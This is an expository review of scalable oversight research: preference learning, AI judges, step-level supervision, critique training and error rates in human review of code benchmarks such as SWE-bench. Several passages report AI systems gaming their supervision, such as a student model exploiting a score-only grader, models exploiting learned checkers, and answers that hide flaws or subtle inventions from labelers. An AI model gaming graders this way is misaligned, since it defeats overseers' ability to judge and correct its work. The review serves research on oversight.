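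This is good evidence that preferences can be a better signal than casual demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about tasks beyond human skill, because the labelers could have written decent summaries themselves. The researchers also couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of careful demonstrations, so it's unclear how much those would have reduced the advantage. They expected preferences to scale better where demonstrating takes great skill, but didn't test this.

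WebGPT allows a more direct comparison, since its demonstrators used the same browser as the model and followed similar instructions on what makes a good answer. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. Their best system was trained to imitate the demonstrations, then wrote 64 answers to each question and gave the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, with ties counted as half, a lead of only 0.24 points in Bradley-Terry terms.

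The comparisons themselves had a larger effect. People preferred the best of 64 answers, as chosen by the reward model, to a single answer from the imitation-only model 68% of the time, a lead of about 0.75 points. Doubling the number of demonstrations added only about 0.13 points, so matching that lead through imitation would take nearly six doublings if the trend continued. The test isn't quite fair, because the imitation-only model got one attempt instead of 64. But extra attempts only help if something can pick out a good one, and the reward model learned to do that from people's choices.

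Checking a factual claim often takes expertise, even with a search engine, so the team had WebGPT quote passages from web pages and asked labelers whether those passages supported its answer. This is much easier than judging whether the answer is true, but a supported answer can still be false if the source is wrong. On a test built around common misconceptions, WebGPT sometimes relied on poor sources, and one of its answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The team didn't directly measure how often it made things up, because labelers found subtle inventions hard to spot. The 56% therefore measures labelers' approval, which can rise without the answers becoming more correct.

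### Learning from ranked failures

Preferences can also make poor demonstrations more useful. Suppose three recordings of Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall, show players clearing 5, 10 and 20 bricks. A model that copies the best recording will clear about 20. But a reward model trained to score the third recording above the others may learn to give higher scores for clearing more bricks. It would then score a game with 200 bricks cleared above all three recordings, and reinforcement learning could look for a way to play such a game.

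Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested this method, called T-REX, on eight Atari games. For each game they took 12 recordings of a partly trained program and ranked them by score. The reward model had to predict which of two excerpts came from the better recording, using the Bradley-Terry formula on images of the screen with the score hidden. A new program then trained on the reward model's output. It beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. These are results for five of them, using the best of three training runs:

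| Game | Best recording | Program trained with T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The rankings didn't have to be very accurate. In another version, six online workers compared each pair of recordings, and the most common answer became the label. These labels were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and the trained program still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. With true rankings of human novices' play, the program beat the best novice in three of five games.

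However, the qualities that make a poor attempt better than a terrible one may not be the ones that make an excellent attempt better than a good one. In Pong, the reward model came to give higher rewards to long games that neither side won or lost by much. In Hero, the program scored zero. Its very high Qbert score may be partly luck, because it came from a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the recordings, and the reward model predicted true scores poorly in that game. For the file function, training on a ranking of poor attempts might reward refusing more paths, which at the extreme would produce a function that refuses every path.

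### Checking every case

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking isn't generally easier than solving. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy with NP only shows that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. He gives an example where checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

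One reply is that supervisors can reject any program they can't follow and ask for a simpler one. This is a good answer if the model makes honest mistakes. It is less convincing if training has favored outputs that look simple but hide a flaw, since the supervisor won't know which ones to reject.

Wentworth's example is hard because the check has to cover every case. Similarly, one unsafe path is enough to show that the file function is insecure, but the function is secure only if every path is safe. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argues that confirming a bug that a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. That seems right, and it is a reason to give supervisors critiques. But confirming a hundred reported bugs doesn't show that there are no others.

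Wentworth similarly argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that everyday products he has bought, such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator, have flaws that buyers fail to notice. Critics respond that building a better refrigerator is still no easier than noticing what is wrong with an existing one. They are right, but supervision also requires someone who is able to judge the work. An expert might need a hundred hours to write a program and one hour to check it, while a beginner may be unable to do either.

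Breaking a judgment into small checks can help, though random checks are much better at catching widespread faults than a single one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes a person questioning a model about an argument they couldn't have produced. In one example, a conference organizer checks a schedule by picking requirements at random, such as whether a speaker is free at a given time. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 20, a single check finds the problem 5% of the time, and ten random checks (which may repeat) find it 40% of the time. If it breaks five of the 20, ten checks find a problem 94% of the time.

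More checks also create more chances to reject correct work. If the organizer misreads 2% of entries and rejects the schedule after any failed check, ten checks will reject a correct schedule 18% of the time. The paper proves that if small checks are sufficiently easier for the person, a series of them can still meet targets for both kinds of error when one large check with the same total effort can't. Its simulations used only language models, so they don't show how often small checks are that much easier for people.

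### Judges who couldn't have answered

Experiments with AI judges suggest that being unable to do a task often makes it harder to judge. Krumdick and colleagues (2025) studied this in *No Free Labels* with 1,200 model responses that people had labeled. According to the summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them reference answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with human annotators.

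This is close to the exception that Leike and colleagues made for yes-or-no questions. If the response is a figure from a financial calculation, a judge may be able to check it only by redoing the calculation. With a reference answer, the judge only has to compare two figures. But someone had to write that answer, so the method relies on a person who can do the task.

Grading instructions can supply some of the missing expertise. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, measured how closely a model judge's grades followed those of human experts. The correlation was 0.20 when the judge used a prompt written by someone without financial expertise, and 0.63 when it used a detailed rubric. Even with the rubric, the judge's grades accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the experts' grades. Human graders who used the rubric reached a correlation of 0.97 with the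 lead expert.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports similar problems in law. Models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides procurement disputes, and scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the exam work, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

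Evaluators can use a set of correct labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, such methods can't reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge would then still need at least 500 with one.

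These AI results don't carry over directly to people. A person who can't write a program may still be able to run it, whereas a model that only reads a response can't run anything. Separate studies of code and mathematics have measured people's error rates. Still, the AI results are evidence against assuming that a judge will be reliable just because judging takes less work.

### When experts disagree

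Some tasks have no agreed standard of success. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider plans to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree, as with deciding what a research paper implies.

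Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. It is hard to define what a bus looks like, but people can recognize one in a photograph. Preferences can be useful even when judges disagree, because the disagreement averages out if it is mostly random. In the experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of summary comparisons, but training on labelers' preferences still produced better summaries.

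Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A reward model trained on those physicists' preferences would presumably have given higher scores to papers that assumed the aether existed, and asking more physicists wouldn't have helped.

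Another of their examples is combining evidence, which can go wrong even when each piece is correct. Suppose two safety tests each fail to detect a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. If they have the same blind spot, both miss it 10% of the time. A judge who approves each test separately may still be wrong by a factor of ten about how often both fail.

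Physics eventually abandoned the aether because new experiments and theories exposed the mistake. The paper accepts that science often corrects itself this way, but argues that alignment research can't rely on it, since deploying a dangerous system may be how people discover that a safety assessment was wrong. That leaves training on tasks that people can judge and hoping the skill carries over, or giving the judges better help.

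### Visible results and cheap tests

Judging is still easier than doing when the supervisor can see the result, as with a backflip or a summary next to a short post. It is also easier when a simple test can check the answer, as with a Sudoku grid or a round trip through a network. In these cases, the supervisor's lack of skill hardly matters, because whether the output is right doesn't depend on how the model produced it.

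The advantage shrinks or disappears when the answer is only a number or a yes, when the claim is that something contains no flaws at all, or when the judges share a misconception. Judging is also difficult when consequences emerge slowly, as in Leike and colleagues' example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. For such tasks they propose recursive reward modeling, in which models trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. A person judging a novel, for example, might use one model to summarize the plot and another to check the grammar. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assisting models' mistakes would accumulate.

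The same person's preferences can be reliable about whether the file function works and nearly worthless about whether it is secure, but the reward model receives both judgments as a single choice.

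## Error flags and repairs: what negative feedback teaches

A single real mistake refutes a solution, but a supervisor can approve the solution only if every step is right. A supervisor who understands only 15 of the 20 steps in a proof can still refute it if one of those 15 contains a mistake, but can't confirm that the proof is correct. This makes error flags a promising signal for tasks beyond the supervisor's skill. Their main weakness is that they don't include a right answer, so the model has to find one itself.

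### Rejections and approvals on hard tasks

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hard problems and solves 100. Its supervisor rejects 80% of the wrong solutions and 20% of the right ones. That makes 740 rejections, of which 720 (97%) are correct, and 260 approvals, of which only 80 (31%) are correct. If the model solved 900 of the problems instead, 97% of the same supervisor's approvals would be correct, but only 31% of the rejections would be.

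Rejections on hard tasks are therefore reliable, but partly because most solutions are wrong. If 90% are wrong, a supervisor who rejected solutions at random would be right 90% of the time. For the same reason, the model learns little from a rejection. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Learning that a particular solution is wrong provides 0.15 bits. Learning which of its 20 steps is the first wrong one can provide as much as 4.3 more.

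Developers can remove many false rejects by asking a second person to check only the flagged places, because a reported mistake is easier to confirm than to find. An approval doesn't point to a particular place, so checking it means reviewing the whole solution again.

Two people reviewing a program separately can provide an estimate of how many mistakes they both missed. Suppose one finds ten mistakes, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's mistakes. If they also found 40% of all mistakes, there are 20 in total, and six remain after combining the lists. But this assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If neither has heard of symbolic links, the estimate leaves out every mistake involving them. Planting known bugs in the program has a similar limit, because it only measures how well reviewers find bugs like the planted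 ones.

### Labels up to the first mistake

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study to use flags that mark where an error occurs. People labeled each step of a model's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset as right, wrong or neutral. Neutral steps were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The training data contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

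The labelers stopped at the first wrong step. This took about as much work as judging the whole solution, since without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake. It also allowed a fairer comparison with outcome labels, which mark only whether the final answer is right. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, but for a wrong one, the step labels also show where the first mistake is and that the earlier steps are sound.

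The team used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates after each step the probability that the step is right. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one bad step rightly gives the whole solution a low score. If a solution has 20 steps at 99% each and one drops to 10%, the score falls from 82% to 8%.

To test the reward model, the researchers had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the reward model chose one solution per problem. Its choices were correct 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained on outcome labels did only slightly better than picking the most common answer. The researchers also tried recent exams that the models couldn't have seen in training, with 100 solutions to choose from:

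| Exam | Most common answer | Outcome labels | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC contests | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All 234 problems | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome model had over ten times as many, but the solutions with step labels were better chosen. For a direct comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model instead of people to label the same solutions in different ways, then trained smaller models on the labels. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. The large model's labels for whole solutions were more useful than an answer checker's, because the checker passes solutions that reach the right answer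 through bad reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues had earlier compared step labels with outcome labels on grade-school mathematics and found that they led to similar accuracy. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and their own to scale, since in their data a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better when both were plentiful.

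The study is good evidence that locating a mistake is worth the effort, but it doesn't show that people can find mistakes in solutions to problems they couldn't solve themselves. The labelers could see the correct final answer, which can reveal that a solution is wrong before they know where. To qualify, they had to pass a test in which at least 75% of their labels agreed with the researchers', so even qualified labelers could disagree with the researchers about where an error was.

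The team also used an answer key to choose which solutions to show people. It mostly picked ones that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. In the experiments with smaller models, this selection made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient. Without known answers, developers could still find convincing solutions, but they wouldn't know which were wrong.

### Step labels without people

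Human step labels are expensive, so later researchers have looked for substitutes, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). In a common method, the model finishes a solution many times from a given step. The step is probably sound if, say, 14 of 20 attempts reach the right answer, and probably a mistake if none do.

This method measures whether the model can succeed from that point, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. An excellent step would look bad if the model couldn't build on it, and a mistake would look harmless if the model usually fixed it. The method also needs an answer key.

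*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. It trains a model to reason about a solution's steps and then predict whether the outcome is correct, and rewards only the prediction. The model also gets better at judging steps, presumably because finding a bad step helps it predict the outcome.

Another approach trains step checkers with formal verification tools, which test steps against strict logical rules. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further and replaces the learned checker with programmed checks where possible, partly because a model can learn to exploit a learned checker's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) also emphasizes this danger.

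Step checking has spread beyond mathematics to biology protocols, where *BioPRM* (2026) provides a judgment on each step, the type of error, and a separate judgment on the whole protocol. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that learned step scorers often do poorly on problems harder than those in the usual training sets, and worse than models prompted to write critiques.

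### Penalizing wrong answers

When training penalizes a mistake, its probability has to go somewhere else. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out where it goes. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If the model chose token *y* in a wrong answer, and *p* stands for the probabilities before the update, the penalty changes the scores in proportion to

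−*p*(*y*) × (1 − *p*(*y*)) for the chosen token,

+*p*(*y*) × *p*(*v*) for every other token *v*.

The other tokens gain according to how probable they already were. The table applies one such update, with a step size of 1, to a choice between a mistake that gets the penalty, a second mistake, and the right continuation:

| | Before | After | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized mistake | 60% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
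| Other mistake | 10% | 11% | 39.9% | 51.7% |
| Right continuation | 30% | 38% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the first case, the model already assigns the right continuation a reasonable probability, so the penalty helps a lot. In the second, nearly all the probability moves to the other mistake. More flags can suppress that mistake too, but there may be thousands of ways to get a hard problem wrong. Learning from flags therefore works best when the model already gets the problem right some of the time.

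The experiments fit this account. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from its correct attempts, through rewards, and another only from its wrong attempts, through penalties. The researchers then measured how often the models solved a problem in one try, and how often at least one of 256 tries was right:

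| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (a standard method, PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

Penalties alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, although the model never trained on a correct answer. But the share of MATH problems it could solve in 256 tries didn't change. It mainly became more likely to choose solutions it could already find. On AIME 2025, the improvement from 46.7% to 53.3% is only two problems out of 30. Rewards alone reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 tries, because the model concentrated on the few solutions it had already found.

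Another experiment shows even more clearly that penalties can bring out existing skill. The researchers took a model that scores 94.5% on MATH when it reasons at length and trained it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone brought its score to 94.0%, while rewards alone produced no improvement.

Even with perfect labels, performance fell noticeably after hundreds of training steps with penalties alone. Keeping the rewards at a tenth of their usual weight avoided this and matched the best one-try score on MATH. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning.

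Penalties barely affect tokens the model is almost certain about, which can be an advantage because these are often ordinary grammar. If a token's probability is 99%, a penalty changes its score only about a twenty-fifth as much as at 50%. But this also means that penalties do little to correct mistakes the model is confident about.

An answer checker supplied all the labels in this study. With human flags, training on penalties alone would have the clear benefit of not rewarding missed mistakes, which ordinary reinforcement learning would treat as successes. But a missed mistake can still become more common. If the supervisor never notices the "other mistake" in the second case above, each penalty on the first mistake makes the model more likely to make the unnoticed one.

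### Finding the step that mattered

Penalizing a whole solution also penalizes its good steps, which could teach a model to avoid sound algebra. In the main part of the data from Lightman and colleagues, only 13% of solutions ended in the right answer, but 74% of the labeled steps were correct.

To measure how much this matters, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, estimated the chance of success after each step by letting the model finish the solution several times. Suppose the chance is 60% after step 1, 65% after step 2, 60% after step 3, and 5% after steps 4 and 5. Step 4 lowered the chance by 55 points, so training should discourage that step. The researchers call this change in the chance of success the step's advantage.

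In their main experiments, they cut each wrong solution off at the first step where the estimated chance of success was lowest, then trained the model to prefer a correct solution to the truncated one. On two sets of mathematics problems, this worked as well as imitating solutions to eight times as many problems. Pairing whole wrong solutions with whole correct ones, which used the same kind of attempts but didn't locate the mistake, did no better than imitation.

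Approving whole solutions causes the opposite problem. The researchers inserted misleading steps into solutions that still reached the right answer, then trained a model on them. It did worse than the model they had started from and often produced more misleading steps. This also explains why adding more of the model's own correct solutions eventually stopped helping, since the checker looked only at the final answer and let bad steps through.

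This study didn't use human labels either. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the problems and reference answers, which the researchers assumed were correct, and a program compared the final answers. The result gives a supervisor who doesn't know the answer a good reason to try to locate mistakes, but no way to do so.

The most useful mistakes to flag may also be the hardest to notice. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. An answer checker rejects these as easily as absurd answers, but a person would probably find them harder to reject.

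Locating mistakes could also help with imitation, since wrong solutions often contain good reasoning. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a model that imitated only solutions with wrong answers improved substantially, but did 5–10% worse than one trained on correct solutions to the same problems.

### Learning to write critiques

Flags can also serve as text for the model to imitate. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave a model a question and someone else's answer, and trained it to reproduce a critique by GPT-4o. In the tests, the model simply answered questions without writing any critiques. These are the average scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests, after training on 50,000 examples of each kind:

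| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| Original answers, many of them wrong | 35.1% |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4% |
| Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o mini | 52.0% |
| Critiques by GPT-4o, short ones only | 55.2% |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 57.1% |

Critiques of flawed answers were more useful than good answers to the same questions. Length explains only a small part of the difference, since short critiques did nearly as well. The critiques didn't have to be very accurate. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of them and found that about 20% missed errors, objected to correct steps or gave imprecise explanations.

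However, this is weaker evidence for error flags than it looks. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the original answers correct, so more than half of the critiques were approvals. Critiques can also explain how to fix a mistake, in which case the model also learns from repairs. And GPT-4o could solve many of these problems itself. The model would learn much less from a critique by someone who notices that step 4 is wrong but doesn't know what should replace it.

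The student scored 67.5% on the AMC 2023 contest, against 47.5% for an earlier version of GPT-4o. But a student trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers scored 62.5%, so most of this ability probably came from the student's own earlier training. Practice in writing critiques also didn't make the student good at correcting itself. When it critiqued and revised its own answers, it missed errors, flagged correct solutions, and did worse than when it answered directly.

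### How much a partial repair is worth

A repair gives the model something to aim for, which an error flag doesn't. But making a repair takes more skill, and the supervisor may be able to improve an answer only slightly. Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims analyzed this situation in their theory of coactive learning.

Suppose the best possible answer is worth 100 points and the model's answer is worth 40. A supervisor whose repairs close a fraction α of the gap returns an answer worth 70 points if α is 0.5, but only 43 points if α is 0.05. Regret is the gap between the best answer and the one the model showed. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that after *T* repairs,

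average regret ≤ 2*R*‖*w*\*‖ / (α√*T*).

Here an answer's value is a weighted sum of its features, *w*\* is the list of correct weights, ‖*w*\*‖ is its length, and *R* is the greatest length that a list of features can have. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The learner isn't given *w*\*. It shows the answer that scores highest under its current weights, receives a repair, then adds the repair's features to its weights and subtracts the original answer's.

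The proof starts from the fact that the learner rated its own answer at least as highly as the repair, so the update never has a positive component along the current weights. After *T* repairs, the weights' length is therefore at most 2*R*√*T*. Every real improvement moves the weights toward *w*\*, so the improvements add up to at most 2*R*‖*w*\*‖√*T*. Each improvement is at least α times the regret in that round, so dividing this total by α and *T* gives the formula.

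If *R* and ‖*w*\*‖ are both 1, it takes 1,600 repairs to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 when α is 0.5, and 160,000 when α is 0.05. Repairs a tenth as good make the guaranteed regret ten times as high, and it takes 100 times as many to make up for this. The regret still approaches zero in both cases. In principle, a supervisor can therefore lead a model to the best answer through small improvements, even without being able to produce or recognize that answer.

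This depends on the supervisor being able to improve every answer that still has a gap. When a repair falls short of the required improvement, the bound has an extra term, equal to the average shortfall divided by α. Suppose the model has fixed the prefix test in the file function but not the hole involving links, and the supervisor, who has never heard of links, returns the function unchanged. If the gap is *g*, the improvement should have been α*g* but was zero, so the extra term is α*g*/α = *g*. The guarantee then allows the whole gap to remain, however many repairs the supervisor makes. The same happens when a model becomes so good that its supervisor can no longer find anything to improve.

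Repairs can also take more attention than they are worth. In an early phase of their project, which provided only about 5% of the labels, Lightman and colleagues let labelers write a step themselves when every step the model suggested was wrong. The model often continued with reasonable remarks that made frustratingly slow progress, or made new mistakes that needed constant supervision. The team switched to labeling complete solutions and had labelers stop at the first mistake.

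### Comparing feedback types on the same tasks

Few experiments compare these signals directly. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of feedback on ten simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or merging a car into traffic. They trained a reward model on each type, then used its scores to train a new program.

The feedback types included ratings from 1 to 10, pairwise preferences and demonstrations. Corrections in this study were repairs. A trained expert program started from the same situation as a weaker program, and the researchers kept the expert's attempt if it scored higher than the weaker program's. Descriptions gave an average score to a group of similar situations and actions, and descriptive preferences compared two such groups. A program, not people, generated all of this feedback from the task's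 true score or from the expert programs.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, though demonstrations did better on a swimming task. Other types of feedback matched or beat pairwise preferences across the tasks, which is a reason not to treat preferences as the default. But the comparison used about 10,000 examples of each type, regardless of how much effort each example would take a person to provide. A person could probably compare two clips in a few seconds, but might be unable to take over a simulated robot and outperform it. The researchers also acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

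Reward models trained on corrections and demonstrations agreed less with the true score than the other reward models did. But a reward model can be wrong about many situations and still lead a program to behave well. On a task with a humanoid figure, programs performed almost as well as the experts even though their reward models agreed poorly with the true score.

Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and preferences lost much of their agreement with the true score. Those trained on descriptions were more stable, and those trained on demonstrations started with less agreement but lost less of it. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the programs trained on corrections. The researchers suggest that noise blurs small differences between attempts, so the reward model learns mainly from clear ones.

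The simulation provides useful evidence about careless supervisors, but not about those who can't do the task themselves. It reversed some preferences, mostly between attempts of similar quality, and slightly altered an expert's recorded movements to imitate flawed demonstrations. A person who can't do a task makes larger mistakes, which affect everything that follows, and may make the same ones every time.

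Combining the signals had mixed results. Averaging all six reward models did as well as the best single type of feedback on one running task, but no better than the average type on a walking task. In preliminary tests with fewer types, adding corrections, which had done worst there, tended to make combinations worse.

### Scores and written feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks without an answer key. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger model stood in for the expert, writing a detailed evaluation of an output and then scoring it. They aimed to use as few of these evaluations as possible.

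Most of the training used a weaker grader, built from the same model as the student. Training against this grader helped at first, but then the expert's scores began to fall while the grader's kept rising. The researchers therefore collected new evaluations from the expert at intervals and used them to update the grader. They measured success by PGR, where 100% means doing as well as a student trained directly on the expert's scores:

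| Weaker grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| With a rubric based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer evaluations | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert evaluations | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The written part of the evaluations appears to have mattered a lot. In the story task, the researchers trained another grader on only the scores from the same number of evaluations. After every update, the student began to exploit this grader within 200 training steps. A grader trained on written feedback without scores did as well as one trained on complete evaluations when both had the same amount of data.

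This fits the results from mathematics, where knowing what is wrong with an attempt helps far more than knowing only that it failed. However, the grader trained on scores produced a number immediately, while the others wrote an evaluation first, so some of their advantage may come from reasoning before grading. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

The expert was also much more capable than the student. Ye and Benton present this as a model of human experts who can still judge the work but don't have time to judge all of it. A supervisor who misunderstands the task could write equally detailed feedback, and the grader would learn that misunderstanding.

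## How often people misjudge code and mathematics

Two experts who check the same mathematical proof agree about nine times in ten on whether it is right. When both reject it, they agree only about half the time on where the first error is. The tests and reference solutions used to grade code often contain mistakes, even after several experts have checked them. These experts usually had a correct solution to compare with or could have done the task themselves, so people judging work beyond their skill will probably do worse.

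Most of these studies measure disagreement, which isn't the same as error. Two judges may agree and both be wrong, or they may notice the same flaw but give different verdicts because they differ on how much it matters. To measure error directly, researchers need to know which verdict is correct, and the simplest way to ensure this is to give people work that contains known mistakes.

### Reviewing code with known flaws

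In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known security flaws. None found every flaw, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Some of the apparent skill at finding mistakes may therefore be a willingness to object, which reduces false accepts but adds false rejects.

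Reviewers also miss flaws they could find if they looked for them. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people review code that contained a vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it, and adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. Asking a supervisor whether the file function is secure would probably work much better than asking whether it is good, but a supervisor who has never heard of symbolic links may still miss the flaw.

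### How three reviewers let faulty tasks through

Larger studies concern SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). Each task starts from a bug report or feature request that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the developers' change, and has to write its own change. The model's change counts as working if it passes a set of hidden tests. The most important of these tests came with the developers' change, so they may check for details that other good solutions don't share.

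OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove unfair tasks. OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Each task got separate ratings from three developers. All 93 had passed a qualifying test, though they weren't necessarily experts on the projects. In one task, the tests required a warning with the exact wording that the original developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

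OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. If reviewers make mistakes independently and each misses 30% of faulty tasks, only 2.7% of faulty tasks survive this rule. But if each reviewer also objects to 10% of sound tasks, the rule removes 27% of the sound ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, and accepted this to be more confident in the remaining tasks.

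Many of those tasks were faulty. OpenAI chose 500 of them to form SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 it re-examined 138 that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had material faults.

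That rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because the model's repeated failures had already made these 138 suspicious. Even if the other 362 were flawless, 82 of the 500 tasks that passed the first screening, or 16%, were faulty. The screening had removed about 1,160 tasks. If all of those were faulty, it missed 6.6% of the faulty tasks, and if some were sound, it missed a larger share.

Some of this may be disagreement rather than error, since the second group of reviewers may have used a stricter standard. But the examples look like plain errors. One task asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a good solution that uses another name fails. In another task, the original developers had fixed three problems at once. The description mentions only one, but the tests check all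 three.

These faults are hard to notice in advance because the reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that the tests would reject. The later reviewers had a hint, since a capable model kept failing the tasks they looked at.

Faulty tests can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's later releases, which let it pass. If developers used such tests as rewards in training, they would be rewarding memory of one particular solution.

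### Strict tests get noticed and lenient ones don't

OpenAI initially recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew this advice later in 2026 after checking that benchmark too, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, including models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. In one review of those 286, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and read the surrounding code, then a researcher made the final judgment, labeling 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were labeled as broken.

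No answer key shows which count is closer to the truth. The reviews also weren't fully independent, since the engineers could read the AI analysis after forming their own first judgment. The 74% agreement cited in news reports refers to the categories of fault that the AI review reported, not to whether a task was broken.

The reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI review.

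*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post from February 2026, had already pointed out this problem. It checked 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from the AI model Claude and found many lenient tests. In one task it describes, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both relevant tests supplied one, so a solution that still required an email would have passed.

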